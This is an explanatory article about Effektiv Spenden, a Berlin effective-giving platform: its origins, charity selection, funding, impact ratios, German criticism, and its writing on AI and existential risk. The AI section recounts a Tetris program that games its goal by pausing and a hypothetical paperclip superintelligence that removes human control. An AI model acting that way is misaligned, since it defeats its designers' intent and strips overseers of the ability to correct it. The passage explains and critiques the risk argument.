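# Effektiv Spenden: its blog and annual reports, and how it treats AI and existential risk

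## What is Effektiv Spenden, and what does it publish?

Effektiv Spenden (the name means roughly "effective giving") is a non-profit donation platform in Berlin. It collects money from donors in Germany, Switzerland and Austria and passes it on to charities that specialist researchers recommend. Sebastian Schwiecker, an economist, co-founded it in early 2019, and it began work that April. It has since raised €110 million, according to *How to fundraise € 110,000,000 for effective charities*, EA Berlin's announcement of a talk by the platform's director of donor relations.

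The platform comes out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. It offers the public something narrower, effective giving, which means choosing charities by how much good each euro can be expected to do. A person can give this way without adopting the movement's ideas about careers or the far future.

Effektiv Spenden is a regranting service. It takes in donations and passes them on to other charities so that donors can deduct them from tax. A donor picks a charity or a cause on the website and pays Effektiv Spenden, which issues a donation receipt and forwards the money. Legally, it is a limited company with charitable status, and Schwiecker gives its official name as "UES – Gemeinnützige GmbH für effektives Spenden". Staff also advise large donors and recruit for Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise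 to give away at least a tenth of their income. The recruiting is small in scale. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* lists 34 full pledges and 14 trial pledges for Effektiv Spenden.

### Why it began in 2019

The platform was started partly because the Effective Altruism Foundation, also based in Berlin, changed its priorities. The foundation had been raising money for charities close to the movement, building a German-speaking community and researching "s-risks", meaning futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. It then decided to step back from community building in Germany and concentrate on the research. In the foundation's *Donation advice*, the staff claim particular expertise in giving related to the risks of artificial intelligence, especially those that could lead to astronomical suffering. The foundation had helped to set up the platform, which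 moved towards the general public at about the time the foundation turned to AI and the long-term future.

Schwiecker's working hypothesis was that many more people would donate effectively than would ever become committed effective altruists. So in its first year, Effektiv Spenden's site kept to causes with broad appeal, used pictures to reach donors' emotions, and used the term "effective altruism" only on its FAQ page. Effektiv Spenden also sought coverage from television, radio and newspapers. The team also kept the brands apart because effective giving is a much simpler idea than effective altruism, and they thought publicising it separately would expose the movement to less risk from clumsy outreach.

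A survey of donors gave the hypothesis some early support. Of the 326 people who answered in 2019, 49% rated their knowledge of effective altruism at one or two out of five, and 46% said they had found the site through outreach activities. However, respondents made up only 45% of that year's donors, and people who fill in a form after donating may differ from those who skip it.

### How it chooses charities

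Effektiv Spenden relies on charity evaluators, which research charities and recommend the most cost-effective ones. It did not set out to do its own research. At the start it drew on GiveWell, an American group that studies health and poverty programmes; Animal Charity Evaluators; Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs about giving; and Let's Fund, a smaller research and fundraising project.

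For roughly the first seven months, the site offered only charities that GiveWell recommended: the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets; the Malaria Consortium; GiveDirectly, which hands out cash; and Deworm the World, a programme that treats children for parasitic worms. Towards the end of 2019, it added two causes, climate change (the Clean Air Task Force, the Coalition for Rainforest Nations and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) and animal welfare (the Good Food Institute and The Humane League).

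Using other people's research keeps Effektiv Spenden's costs low, and in 2019 the platform ran on one full-time post and less than €60,000. But it has little to offer in fields that no evaluator has covered, and by 2022 this had begun to concern its managers. In *Effektiv Spenden*, a call for funding, the two chief executives asked for €130,000 a year for a head of research (Schwiecker and Schulze, 2022). This person would obtain evaluators' unpublished findings for use in donor advice, ask recommended charities what they could do with a large gift, and assess further organisations on a small scale where recommendations were missing.

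One gap they named was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. They saw research on it as a way to raise money and to influence German public debate about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some organisations in this field were already on the platform. Effektiv Spenden reported in its review of 2021 that these organisations and projects for the effective altruism community together received 3% of that year's donations.

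The defence of democracy shows most clearly how the selection has changed. The platform set up a pooled fund for this cause, in which managers or advisers divide many donors' gifts among charities. Schwiecker illustrated the advantage with CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom. He and his colleagues thought very highly of it, but it had recently attracted so much attention that it might soon have little use for extra money, and a fund can take account of that. The donation form labelled the fund "Beta" because the research behind it was weaker than in the other causes. The fund also supported only work in Germany. Schwiecker readily agreed that money was very unlikely to do the most for democracy there, but the existing research dealt mainly with Germany, and Power for Democracies, a new evaluator that grew out of that research, was still hiring its first staff.

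Schwiecker also said that the platform recommends only options that are tax-exempt in the countries where it works. This excludes investments, for instance in AI companies, even if they might do more good. He did not want to remove the GiveWell charities, although he allowed that it "might be true" that money spent on existential risk does more than ten times as much good as money spent on extreme poverty, as many effective altruists think. All these comments predate 2025, so they give only an outline of the selection in 2026: evaluators' recommendations in the established causes and at least one pooled fund, all within the limits of tax law.

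### What it publishes

Effektiv Spenden publishes most of its writing for donors in German, and its writing for the effective altruism movement, including possible funders, in English.

The articles on its website belong to the first group. They explain a problem to general readers and direct them to charities working on it. They have no fixed publication schedule. One example is *Künstliche Intelligenz: Ein existenzielles Risiko für die Menschheit* ("Artificial intelligence: an existential risk for humanity"), which Giving What We Can later adapted for its English-language site. The German site's managers also planned to publish lightly adapted translations of English texts on effective giving.

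The newsletter's schedule is less clear. The platform's outreach plans included the newsletter in 2020, and by 2022 Schwiecker and Schulze wanted to hire someone to write for it. In an undated comment, Schwiecker said he would "probably" send an issue later that day announcing that the association Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland had taken over effektiveraltruismus.de, an introductory website about the movement. This suggests that issues go out occasionally rather than on fixed dates, but a single remark is weak evidence.

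Effektiv Spenden reviews its own work each year for donors and sponsors. The review of 2022 was published in German. For English readers, the platform posted a summary of an impact evaluation on 1 December 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The summary uses two measures, the leverage ratio and the counterfactual multiplier. The leverage ratio is the number of euros passed to charities for each euro the platform spends on itself. The counterfactual multiplier is the same ratio, excluding donations that would have reached such charities anyway. Effektiv Spenden describes this analysis as a complement to the German review, so readers without German get the ratios for 2022 but not the fuller account. The forum also has English reviews of 2019 and 2021.

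English posts of this kind appear irregularly, and several are also requests for money. Late in 2021 Effektiv Spenden asked forum readers for €150,000 to expand the platform. In a post of 31 May 2022, Schwiecker and Schulze asked for up to €3.6 million over two years. Because these posts were meant to raise money, their writers had good reason to present the platform's record and prospects favourably.

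Schwiecker and Schulze wrote that content marketing, which means attracting donors through useful articles instead of advertisements, had been their most successful marketing so far. They said the articles had brought in journalists and donors, including some major donors, with little effort. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. People who gave €100,000 or more supplied 58% of the money in 2021, so an article that persuades one such donor can pay for itself many times over. They proposed spending €60,000 a year on a head of content, who would write for the website, newsletter and social media, edit colleagues' drafts and keep older pages up to date.

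### Who pays for the platform

Effektiv Spenden's running costs rose from under €60,000 in 2019 to about €660,000 a year by May 2022, when it had the equivalent of five full-time staff. Private sponsors covered much of this, giving about €450,000 in 2021, although Schwiecker and Schulze warned that a few large one-off gifts had inflated the figure. Donors can also add a "co-donation", in effect a tip for the platform, when they give to a charity.

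The rest came largely from institutions within effective altruism. *Effektiv-Spenden.org*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, puts the support from Effective Altruism Funds, a group of grant-making funds, at nearly $250,000 by July 2022. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave €2.18 million for general support, equal to more than three years of running costs at the 2022 rate. The grant falls under the funder's programme for "growing and empowering the EA community". Its description mentions communicating effective altruism and effective giving to German-speaking audiences, but not existential risk. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant's dollar value as $2.12 million and changed it to $2,322,542 in February 2025, while the amount in euros stayed the same.

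Open Philanthropy does file a second 2022 grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It gave €26,000 to translate *The Life You Can Save*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, into German and distribute it free as an ebook and audiobook. But the book is about the duty to help people in extreme poverty, so the label shows something about how Open Philanthropy hoped to find recruits and very little about Effektiv Spenden's own priorities.

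### The German criticism of choosing by measured effect

Effective giving remains marginal in Germany, though it has drawn more debate than its size would suggest. A 2020 study put donations that follow effective altruist criteria at about €11.3 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the €11.7 billion donation market.

*Where Does All the Money Go?*, Wolfgang Mulke's profile of Schwiecker for the Goethe-Institut, reports two objections to such giving. Thomas Gebauer of the aid and human rights organisation medico international says it leaves the causes of misery untouched: "Aid like this perpetuates misery, it doesn't alleviate it." Kai Fischer, a social marketing expert, thinks it excludes the people who are worst off, for example in remote regions, because help costs more there.

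Georg von Schnurbein (2021), in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, develops both points at greater length. Von Schnurbein, who directs the Center for Philanthropy Studies at the University of Basel, criticises the movement as a whole and does not name Effektiv Spenden. He argues that demanding demonstrable effect favours projects with quick, countable results, such as bed nets, over slow work on human rights, political participation or institutions. He argues that it also favours people who are easy to reach, because the most effective programmes are standardised and large, and neither is possible in a disaster or an unstable state.

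He also warns of false exactness, using deworming as his example. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treating children for worms improved their health and schooling at very low cost. Later studies confirmed the effect only in part or not at all, which von Schnurbein attributes to worms being unusually common and aggressive in the region of the first study. Deworm the World received about a seventh of Effektiv Spenden's payouts in 2019. According to Mulke, Schwiecker likes to illustrate effective giving with research from Kenya, co-authored by Kremer, which found that $100 buys around 100 extra days of school through scholarships, 260 through uniforms and 5,000 through deworming. A donor can accept the later doubts and still pay for deworming, because a cheap treatment may be worth buying on a modest chance of a large benefit, but nobody should expect the figure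 of 5,000 days to hold wherever children have worms.

Von Schnurbein considers the lack of systemic solutions the most serious charge, but his paper includes a counterexample. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation launched a popular initiative in Zurich to increase spending on development aid, with effectiveness and transparency as criteria. Almost 70% of voters approved it in 2019, and the city's development aid budget rose from three or four million francs a year to about eight million. Fischer's objection is harder to answer, because better data would not remove it. If help costs three times as much in a remote village, a ranking by good per euro will put the village last unless the help there also does three times as much good.

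Mulke's article quotes Schwiecker on the German quality seals for charities, but not in reply to these critics. He thinks the seals protect donors from dodgy organisations but give little indication of how good an organisation's work is. The closest thing to a reply is the platform's democracy fund, which pays for the kind of institutional work that von Schnurbein thought the method would neglect. The platform offered this fund before it had research on democracy as strong as its research on other causes.

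The dispute continues. In a *Helfen* podcast episode of 20 November 2026, Schleidgen and Wolkenstein ask who has a say in what counts as effective, and whether private donors should step in where states fail. Von Schnurbein had put the first worry more sharply, describing an "altruistic dictator" who decides for everyone which programmes deserve support. A handful of evaluators, several of them American or British, make most of these decisions for Effektiv Spenden, along with a small staff in Berlin who select from the evaluators' lists. Donors choose among the remaining options and are free to give elsewhere.

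## How does it measure its results, and how reliable are the figures?

The evidence for the leverage ratio and the counterfactual multiplier differs greatly in quality. The total that Effektiv Spenden raises comes from payment records. The additional money, which Schwiecker and Schulze call the central measure of their core business, depends on what thousands of donors would have done without the platform.

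### The sums raised

| Year | Raised (€ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | Platform's annual review |
| 2020 | 2.84 | Platform's annual review |
| 2021 | 18.86 | Platform's annual review |
| 2022 | 15.3 | Platform's impact evaluation |
| 2023 | about 19 | Comment on the EA Forum |
| 2024 | about 23 | Converted from about $25 million |
| 2025 | about 30 | Announcement of a staff talk |
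| All years | about 110 | Announcement of a staff talk |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are the least reliable. The 2023 figure comes from a comment under *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*, a forum post about a different organisation. The same comment gives 13 million for 2022, €2.3 million less than the platform reported. The 2024 figure comes from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo by a Giving What We Can staff member that draws on a survey of fundraising organisations. Milli, an organiser of EA Berlin's events, gave the 2025 figure and the overall total. The yearly figures add up to about €109 million, so the combined amount for 2023 and 2024 is probably about right.

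Donations grew more than sixfold in 2021, and about two-thirds of the increase came from a small number of people who gave €100,000 or more. Their share of the money rose from 21% in 2020 to 58% in 2021, according to Effektiv Spenden. Their gifts grew from about €0.6 million to €10.9 million, while everyone else's more than tripled, from about €2.2 million to €7.9 million. The platform reached some of these large donors through its partner organisation legacies.now and other philanthropic advisers.

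Switzerland accounted for 48% of the 2021 total. Effektiv Spenden had set up a Swiss non-profit that year with support from the Effective Altruism Foundation, and much of the Swiss money came from major donors. Some growth also came from donors who were already giving. In its review of 2019, Effektiv Spenden planned to take over the foundation's donation service in late 2020, which would bring in over €1 million a year. It acknowledged that this would add little to the money reaching effective charities. However, €1 million is about 5% of the 2021 total, so the takeover explains little of that year's growth.

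Donations fell by 19% in 2022, and for a time the platform seemed to have stopped growing. Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2024 memo)* describes "relative stagnation" at several of the larger organisations, including Effektiv Spenden. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* says the platform may have hit a ceiling at $20–25 million a year, although it might still find new audiences in the same countries. Donations then rose by about 40% in 2025, to about $35 million, more than half of the $64 million raised by all the national platforms of this kind. Moore concludes that the model has not yet reached a ceiling in any market.

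One good year is weak evidence for that conclusion. Moore also notes that a small share of donors provides much of the money at almost all such organisations, and a few large gifts could account for the extra $10 million. In its review of 2021, the platform estimated that it had about 0.1% of the German and Swiss donation market and could reach 3% or more, which would mean roughly €570 million a year. It raised about a twentieth of that in 2025.

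### The split by cause

| Cause | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 64% | 56% |
| Climate change | 32% | 22% |
| Animal welfare | 4% | 19% |
| Existential risk and the effective altruism community | – | 3% |

The 2019 column understates the demand for climate charities. The site offered them for only about a month that year, yet they received €113,508, nearly a third of the annual total. Their share had fallen by 2021, but climate donations had risen to about €4.1 million, so the smaller share does not mean that donors had lost interest.

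The 3% for existential risk and the effective altruism community came to about €570,000. The 2021 split is the latest in the platform's English-language reviews, and it may well have changed since. Moore estimates that about 20% of the money in effective giving as a whole went to reducing global catastrophic risks in 2025. That estimate excludes the two largest organisations, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but includes others such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises very wealthy donors. It is therefore a poor guide to what the public gives through a site like Effektiv Spenden.

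### How the platform arrived at 107 euros for each euro spent

For 2021, Effektiv Spenden reported that every euro spent running the platform had generated €107 for charities. It calculated this leverage ratio by dividing €18.86 million in donations by about €175,000 in costs. The costs were low partly because the platform had, on average, fewer than two full-time staff. A volunteer, Patrick Gruban, also designed and programmed a new donor management system within a few months, replacing external software that had become increasingly expensive. The ratio doesn't include Gruban's unpaid work, which most organisations would have to pay for.

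The €175,000 also excludes most of the cost of TEAMWORK, a coworking space that the platform opened in Berlin in May 2021 for people in the effective altruism movement. Including the parts of the office that the platform does not use, and some other pass-through costs, raises spending to €230,000 and lowers the ratio to 82. The €175,000 figure is reasonable for judging the cost of raising donations, since providing desks for other organisations does not bring in donations. Both figures were preliminary, and the platform warned that its official accounts would differ.

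Neither ratio shows how much of the money the platform caused people to give. To estimate that, Effektiv Spenden borrowed models from the Effective Altruism Foundation and from RC Forward, a Canadian donation platform. The results ranged from €1.8 million to €15.9 million, which the platform converted into a counterfactual multiplier of 11 to 91. (With these rounded figures, the lower end is closer to 10.3.) By these estimates, the platform caused between 10% and 84% of its donations, a range too wide to be of much use.

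Effektiv Spenden nevertheless concluded that it had raised at least ten times its costs "even under extremely conservative assumptions". That holds only with the narrower costs, because €1.8 million is 7.8 times the broader costs of €230,000.

The platform's estimate for 2019, its first year, was more modest. It put its counterfactual multiplier between 1.2 and 2.6, with a best guess of 1.8. Since it had raised about six euros for each euro spent, the best guess implies that roughly 30% of the money raised was additional.

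### The 2023 evaluation

Effektiv Spenden based its December 2023 evaluation largely on surveys its donors filled in after giving. It followed Giving What We Can in looking at three years at a time, so that one unusual year would distort the result less. It also converted the sums to 2022 prices.

| Euros for each euro spent | 2019–2021 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 55.7 | 40.8 |
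| Counterfactual multiplier, best guess | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Counterfactual multiplier, conservative | 10.4 | 7.5 |

Dividing each multiplier by the leverage ratio above it gives the share of donations that the platform estimates it caused. The best guess is about 32% in both periods, and the conservative estimate is between 18% and 19%. On the best guess, the platform caused about €12 million of the €37 million it had raised by the end of 2022, and the other two-thirds would have reached effective charities anyway. On the conservative estimate, it caused about €7 million. These are large sums for a small organisation, and the share is not unusually low. Giving What We Can estimated that it had caused 26% of its pledgers' donations from 2020 to 2022.

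The multipliers fell because costs grew faster than donations. Effektiv Spenden attributes the decline to its investment in staff, and its team grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts in February 2021 to five in May 2022. The drop in donations in 2022 also contributed.

Three-year averages smooth out flukes, but when costs are rising they also hide the latest results. The published ratios imply that the platform spent about €0.6 million in 2022, for a leverage ratio of about 26 that year. The platform put its 2023 ratio at about 20, or 23 including donations it prompted but did not handle. If it still caused about a third of its donations, its counterfactual multiplier for 2023 was between six and eight. The platform said it aimed to return to at least 15.

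The evaluation also states with confidence that each euro spent between 2019 and 2022 produced more than ten additional euros. Its best guesses support this, but its conservative estimate for 2020–2022 is below ten, at 7.5.

Charities can receive more money even when the multiplier falls. A platform that spends €175,000 with a multiplier of 18 causes about €3.2 million in donations, while one that spends €1 million with a multiplier of 7 causes €7 million. Effektiv Spenden says it wants to maximise the additional money raised, as long as its work stays reasonably cost-effective.

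### Weak points in the method

The counterfactual estimate depends mostly on donor surveys, which are weak evidence. A donor who has just given €50 to a malaria charity may not know where the money would have gone otherwise, and the response rate in 2019 was low. Effektiv Spenden accepts that the approach "has many limitations" and calls the whole evaluation an "initial, shallow analysis".

Questions about donors' background offer a partial check. In the surveys reported for 2021, about 24% of donors said they were well versed in effective altruism, 47% said they were somewhat familiar with it, and 29% had never heard of it. The first group could probably have found GiveWell's recommendations without help, though some may give more because the platform makes their gifts tax-deductible. The third group is much less likely to have found such charities alone. These answers are consistent with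 a counterfactual share well above zero and well below 100%, but don't narrow it much further.

Counting survey answers also gives every donor equal weight, although the multiplier depends on how much each one gave. Because large donors give so much of the money, a few of their answers can affect the result more than thousands of others. The platform found that fewer of its major donors were already very familiar with effective altruism, which suggests that it influenced many of them. But some came through professional advisers, who deserve part of the credit for those gifts.

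The evaluation also gives only the average return, because it divides all donations by all costs. Somebody deciding whether to fund the platform needs to know what the next euro would achieve. Effektiv Spenden expects that return to be lower than the average, because the easiest donors to reach come first, but it believed that its new staff would have a high marginal impact. Donations had roughly doubled from their 2022 level by 2025, which fits that belief, although a few large gifts or the growth of the movement could also explain the rise.

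Even the conservative multiplier of 7.5 still leaves room for error, because it is higher than the returns that two funders wanted from fundraising organisations. According to the *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, Open Philanthropy looked for a return of more than two, and often more than five, after adjusting for what would have happened anyway and for the quality of the charities. Founders Pledge asked for two or three. However, the 7.5 is an average and is not adjusted for differences between charities.

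That missing adjustment matters most to donors who care about one cause far more than the others. A euro counts the same whether it goes to bed nets, climate policy or work on existential risk. Suppose a donor who wants to reduce existential risk gives €1 towards the platform's running costs. At the best-guess multiplier of 13.0, with the 2021 split by cause, that euro leads to about €0.39 for existential risk and the effective altruism community combined. The donor would do better to give the euro directly to an organisation working on existential risk, unless they also value the €12.61 that goes to other causes.

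Some omissions make the platform look worse than it is. The evaluation leaves out gifts that donors made directly to charities on Effektiv Spenden's advice. It also doesn't count any benefit from TEAMWORK, where more than 20 organisations had worked by the end of 2021.

### Checks from outside

Effektiv Spenden carried out these evaluations itself, partly to inform potential funders, so outside scrutiny is valuable. Vasco Grilo made one of the first public attempts at this in *Evidence of effectiveness and transparency of a few effective giving organisations*, published on the EA Forum on 1 July 2023. Grilo compared Effektiv Spenden with Giving What We Can and two smaller platforms, Ayuda Efectiva in Spain and Doebem in Brazil. From Effektiv Spenden's published figures, Grilo calculated a leverage ratio of 61.2 for 2019–2021, while Effektiv Spenden later reported 55.7 for the same years.

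Grilo's main complaint was that neither Effektiv Spenden nor the two smaller platforms had published a proper cost-effectiveness analysis. The range of 11 to 91 did not meet this standard, because the borrowed models did not cover what Effektiv Spenden's own donors would otherwise have done. Grilo also criticised the funders. Open Philanthropy had explained its large 2022 grant in a few sentences. Founders Pledge had evaluated Effektiv Spenden, but only for internal use, and had published no explanation of a $179,000 grant in January 2023.

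The platform published its own evaluation five months later, which addressed much of this criticism. Grilo welcomed it in a comment, but complained again in mid-2025 that the platforms still lacked proper analyses. That is too harsh on Effektiv Spenden, which had at least estimated its counterfactual effect from its donors' answers, but it is fair to want newer figures, since the most recent one Grilo could find was the simple ratio for 2023.

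Giving What We Can's memos offer a second outside view, but they test very little. They rely on figures that the organisations supply, and the underlying spreadsheet is not public. Giving What We Can also works with Effektiv Spenden to recruit pledgers.

Giving What We Can's evaluations of its own work are a better model. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) links to the full report and the working sheet, so readers can change an assumption and see the effect on the result. Effektiv Spenden's English summary gives the multipliers but not the survey questions or the rule for turning answers into a counterfactual share. Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* is a template for other platforms. The toolkit also counts the opportunity cost of staff, meaning the value of what they could have done elsewhere. Including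 that cost would probably lower Effektiv Spenden's multiplier, especially for the early years, when a very small team handled millions of euros.

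## What has it written about AI and the long-term future?

Effektiv Spenden at first left out the long-term future, in keeping with its preference for causes with broad appeal. In November 2020, more than a year and a half after the launch, Schwiecker still described the platform to possible funders as a site for such causes. He also listed what each charity had received by then. The total was about €1.03 million across nine charities, none of which worked mainly on existential risk.

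Broad appeal mattered to Schwiecker. When a reader asked that winter why the website did not use gender-neutral German, he replied that it probably would after the next redesign, but that he expected this to reduce donations because most Germans did not write that way. By the same reasoning, discussing human extinction on the website risked reducing donations.

Effektiv Spenden was also taking over effektiveraltruismus.de, the introductory site about effective altruism, with more than 4,000 people on its mailing list. This gave it a separate place for the movement's ideas, so the donation site could stay simple.

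### How existential risk came in

Existential risk first appears as a category in the platform's review of 2021, published in spring 2022. The category also includes the effective altruism community, and together they received 3% of donations. The review contains little else on the subject. Effektiv Spenden regrets that the language barrier keeps good English material from a wider German audience, and cites *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, as one example. Near the end, the review lists what donations can achieve: fewer people in extreme poverty, fewer animals in factory farms, lower emissions, and a reduction in "other" potentially existential risks. The word "other" implies that climate change is one of these risks.

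In their funding request of 31 May 2022, Schwiecker and Schulze said they wanted to hire three full-time researchers on existential risk, to cover pandemic preparedness, conflict between great powers, and AI. The posts would cost €480,000 over two years. They wrote that existential risk had become central to effective altruism, yet there were "almost no publicly available and up-to-date evaluations or donation recommendations".

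These positions were part of a request for seven specialist researchers: three for existential risk, two for the defence of democracy, one for animal welfare and one for climate change. Schwiecker and Schulze mentioned interest or demand from donors for every field except existential risk. The three existential risk researchers would have cost €240,000 a year, which was a lot for a cause with so few donors. It was more than two-fifths of what the platform raised in 2021 for existential risk and the effective altruism community combined.

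It is unclear whether the platform ever hired them. The general grant from Open Philanthropy six months later could have paid for the positions, but it did not commit the platform to this research. In its December 2023 evaluation, Effektiv Spenden reported that its team had grown substantially over the previous year, but did not say which positions it had filled. There is clearer evidence of the proposed work on democracy, in the democracy fund and Power for Democracies.

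### The article on AI

Effektiv Spenden's main known text on the subject is *Künstliche Intelligenz: Ein existenzielles Risiko für die Menschheit*. This account follows Giving What We Can's English adaptation, *Rapid progress in AI*, which may differ from the German in content as well as wording. The adaptation appeared on 2 June 2023 and opens with a public statement issued three days earlier. If the German article opened the same way, Effektiv Spenden must have written or updated it within those three days.

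The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The article lists some of the signatories: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had received the Turing Award for their work on neural networks; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Bill Gates. This is effective evidence for general readers because it shows that insiders share the worry. But people can sign a single sentence about priorities while disagreeing widely about how likely extinction is.

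The article then explains the danger as an "alignment problem", the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match human goals and values. Developers usually build a system to maximise some target or complete a task. If they specify the goal badly, the system may meet it in a way nobody wanted. The article gives the example of a program that was given the goal of not losing at Tetris and paused the game.

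A thought experiment extends this to a superintelligent AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI works out that it could make the most by turning the whole world into a factory, expects people to object, and takes away their ability to control it. A poorly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it are enough for this to end badly, even if the AI doesn't hate humans. The step from Tetris to the paper clips is the weakest part of the explanation, because exploiting a loophole in a game doesn't show that a program can resist being switched off. The article refers readers to Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* for a fuller argument.

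The article cites two pieces of evidence to argue that the danger is serious and near. Hinton had once expected to have 30 to 50 years to prepare, but by 2023 he would not "rule out a year or two". In a 2022 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who answered put the risk that advanced AI would eventually lead to human extinction at 10% or more. The article concedes that the exact risk is uncertain, but argues that it should be taken extremely seriously if the researchers are right.

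This argument does not depend on longtermism. The article never mentions the billions of people who might live in the future, and a one-in-ten chance of extinction would alarm someone who cared only about people alive today. That suits a platform with a broad audience, since readers can accept the conclusion without adopting an unfamiliar moral view.

Finally, the article suggests that some readers could work on AI safety, in research or policy, and that everyone else can donate to non-profits that do independent research, develop good practices, influence policy or inform the public. It doesn't estimate how much a donation would reduce the risk. Such an estimate would be very hard to make, but without one, readers looking for cost-effective charities get a much stronger case that the problem is important than that a donation would do much good.

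Events since then have supported the article's sense of urgency more than Hinton's earlier expectation of several decades. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give two examples, though they are critical of both, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an international research programme on alignment, whose organisers thought existing methods of training and controlling AI would probably not be enough for future systems. Altman has a commercial interest in bold forecasts, and neither example shows that extinction is likely. But governments were now funding work on alignment, a problem the article had introduced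 to its readers using the examples of Tetris and paper clips.

It is uncertain whether Effektiv Spenden published anything on AI, pandemics or nuclear war in 2025 or 2026, since articles in German may have attracted no attention in English.

### Putting "longtermism" into German

The AI article didn't need the word "longtermism", but a German text about the view itself needs a name for it. A part-time translator of longtermist writing held a competition for the best German word, then tested the most promising entries on 32 people in Germany. The translator recruited them through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them €2 each.

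Participants read a short explanation of longtermism and summarised it in their own words. They then rated each term from 1 to 6 as used in two sentences. One sentence defined the view as giving higher priority to the protection of future generations. The other described Clara, a convinced supporter who campaigns for more spending on pandemic prevention. The terms included the English word, the Germanised *Longtermismus*, the more literary *Langzeitismus*, and *Zukunftsschutz*, which means "protection of the future".

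*Zukunftsschutz* scored highest in both sentences, averaging 4.4 and 4.6, compared with 4.0 and 3.9 for the English term. But when the translator asked whether it would be better to have no German name at all, the average answer was 3.97, slightly in favor of keeping the English word (3.5 was neutral). Only 32 people took part and their answers to that question varied widely, so the true average could plausibly be neutral.

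The survey's wording also favoured the winner because, as a commenter pointed out, the definition already contained the word *Schutz*. The translator accepted the criticism and admitted they had preferred *Zukunftsschutz* from the start.

The survey was small, but the stronger objections to *Zukunftsschutz* concern the word itself. It sounds like *Klimaschutz* (climate protection), and several participants had already taken longtermism for a form of environmentalism. It also names an activity, while longtermism is a view about priorities. Someone can want to protect the future without giving that priority over most other things. Confusion with climate protection would matter on a site like Effektiv Spenden's, where climate charities received about seven times as much in 2021 as existential risk and the effective altruism community combined. A donor who read about *Zukunftsschutz* there might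 reasonably conclude that a climate donation covered it.

The translator decided to keep "longtermism" for now, partly because *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* already used it. Germans who looked up the word would otherwise mainly find a critical article in *Der Spiegel*.

### Two German objections

Julian Müller, a doctoral student in practical theology at Tübingen, argues that effective altruism's purpose has shifted from addressing extreme poverty and its consequences to studying and preventing existential risks. He makes this argument in *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), an article published on the website feinschwarz.net in June 2023 or later. He attributes the shift to longtermism, which he associates with Oxford philosophers, Silicon Valley money and dreams of settling space.

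Müller has two main complaints about the new priorities. The first is that some longtermist reasoning gives less weight to saving lives in poor countries, on the grounds that people there contribute less to economic growth and invention. The second is that longtermists play down climate change because it is unlikely to kill everyone, even though the evidence for it is much firmer than for a hostile superintelligence.

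He does not mention Effektiv Spenden, whose record fits his account poorly. More than three-quarters of its donations in 2021 went to poverty and climate change, the two causes he thinks the movement neglects. In his profile for the Goethe-Institut, Mulke lists Schwiecker's adversaries as hunger, disease, poverty, factory farming and climate change, and does not mention AI.

On the movement as a whole, however, Schwiecker and Schulze partly agree with Müller. They too wrote that existential risks "now occupy a central role", and their plan for three researchers on existential risk and one on climate change also favored existential risk. They said two evaluators already covered climate change, but thought both were understaffed. If the shift Müller describes reached Effektiv Spenden, it affected what the managers hoped to research far more than where donors sent their money.

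The AlgorithmWatch paper, published in September 2025, makes a more careful argument. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks matter and that future people count. They object to treating AGI as inevitable, because public debate then shifts to how to control it and away from whether it should be built, by whom, and under what rules. They also object to the arithmetic behind longtermism. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. Loi and colleagues add that the 1% comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency like the results of coin tosses.

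Their paper is about philosophers, AI companies and large funders, and its argument does not mention Effektiv Spenden. Its point about expert opinion still applies to the platform's article, whose main evidence for the size of the risk is a survey of this kind. The article makes no calculation about future lives, so the paper's point about those does not apply to it.

Rejecting subjective probabilities altogether would also be a problem for AlgorithmWatch. Loi and colleagues describe another route to collapse, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and humanity can no longer deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is also a subjective judgement about an unprecedented event. They acknowledge that their claim of a longtermist bias against such risks needs empirical research. Opinions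 are often the only guide to unprecedented events, so the useful question is how much to rely on them.

Effektiv Spenden's practice also counts against the paper's claim that dialogue between longtermists and people who work on present harms is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. The platform funds the defence of democracy in Germany, which is where the paper's alternative route to collapse would begin. Schwiecker keeps the poverty charities on the site, although he accepts that work on existential risk might do far more good. AlgorithmWatch could reply that this avoids the conflict instead of resolving it, since the platform lets each donor decide how much the far future should count.

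## What can a donor concerned about existential risk support through it?

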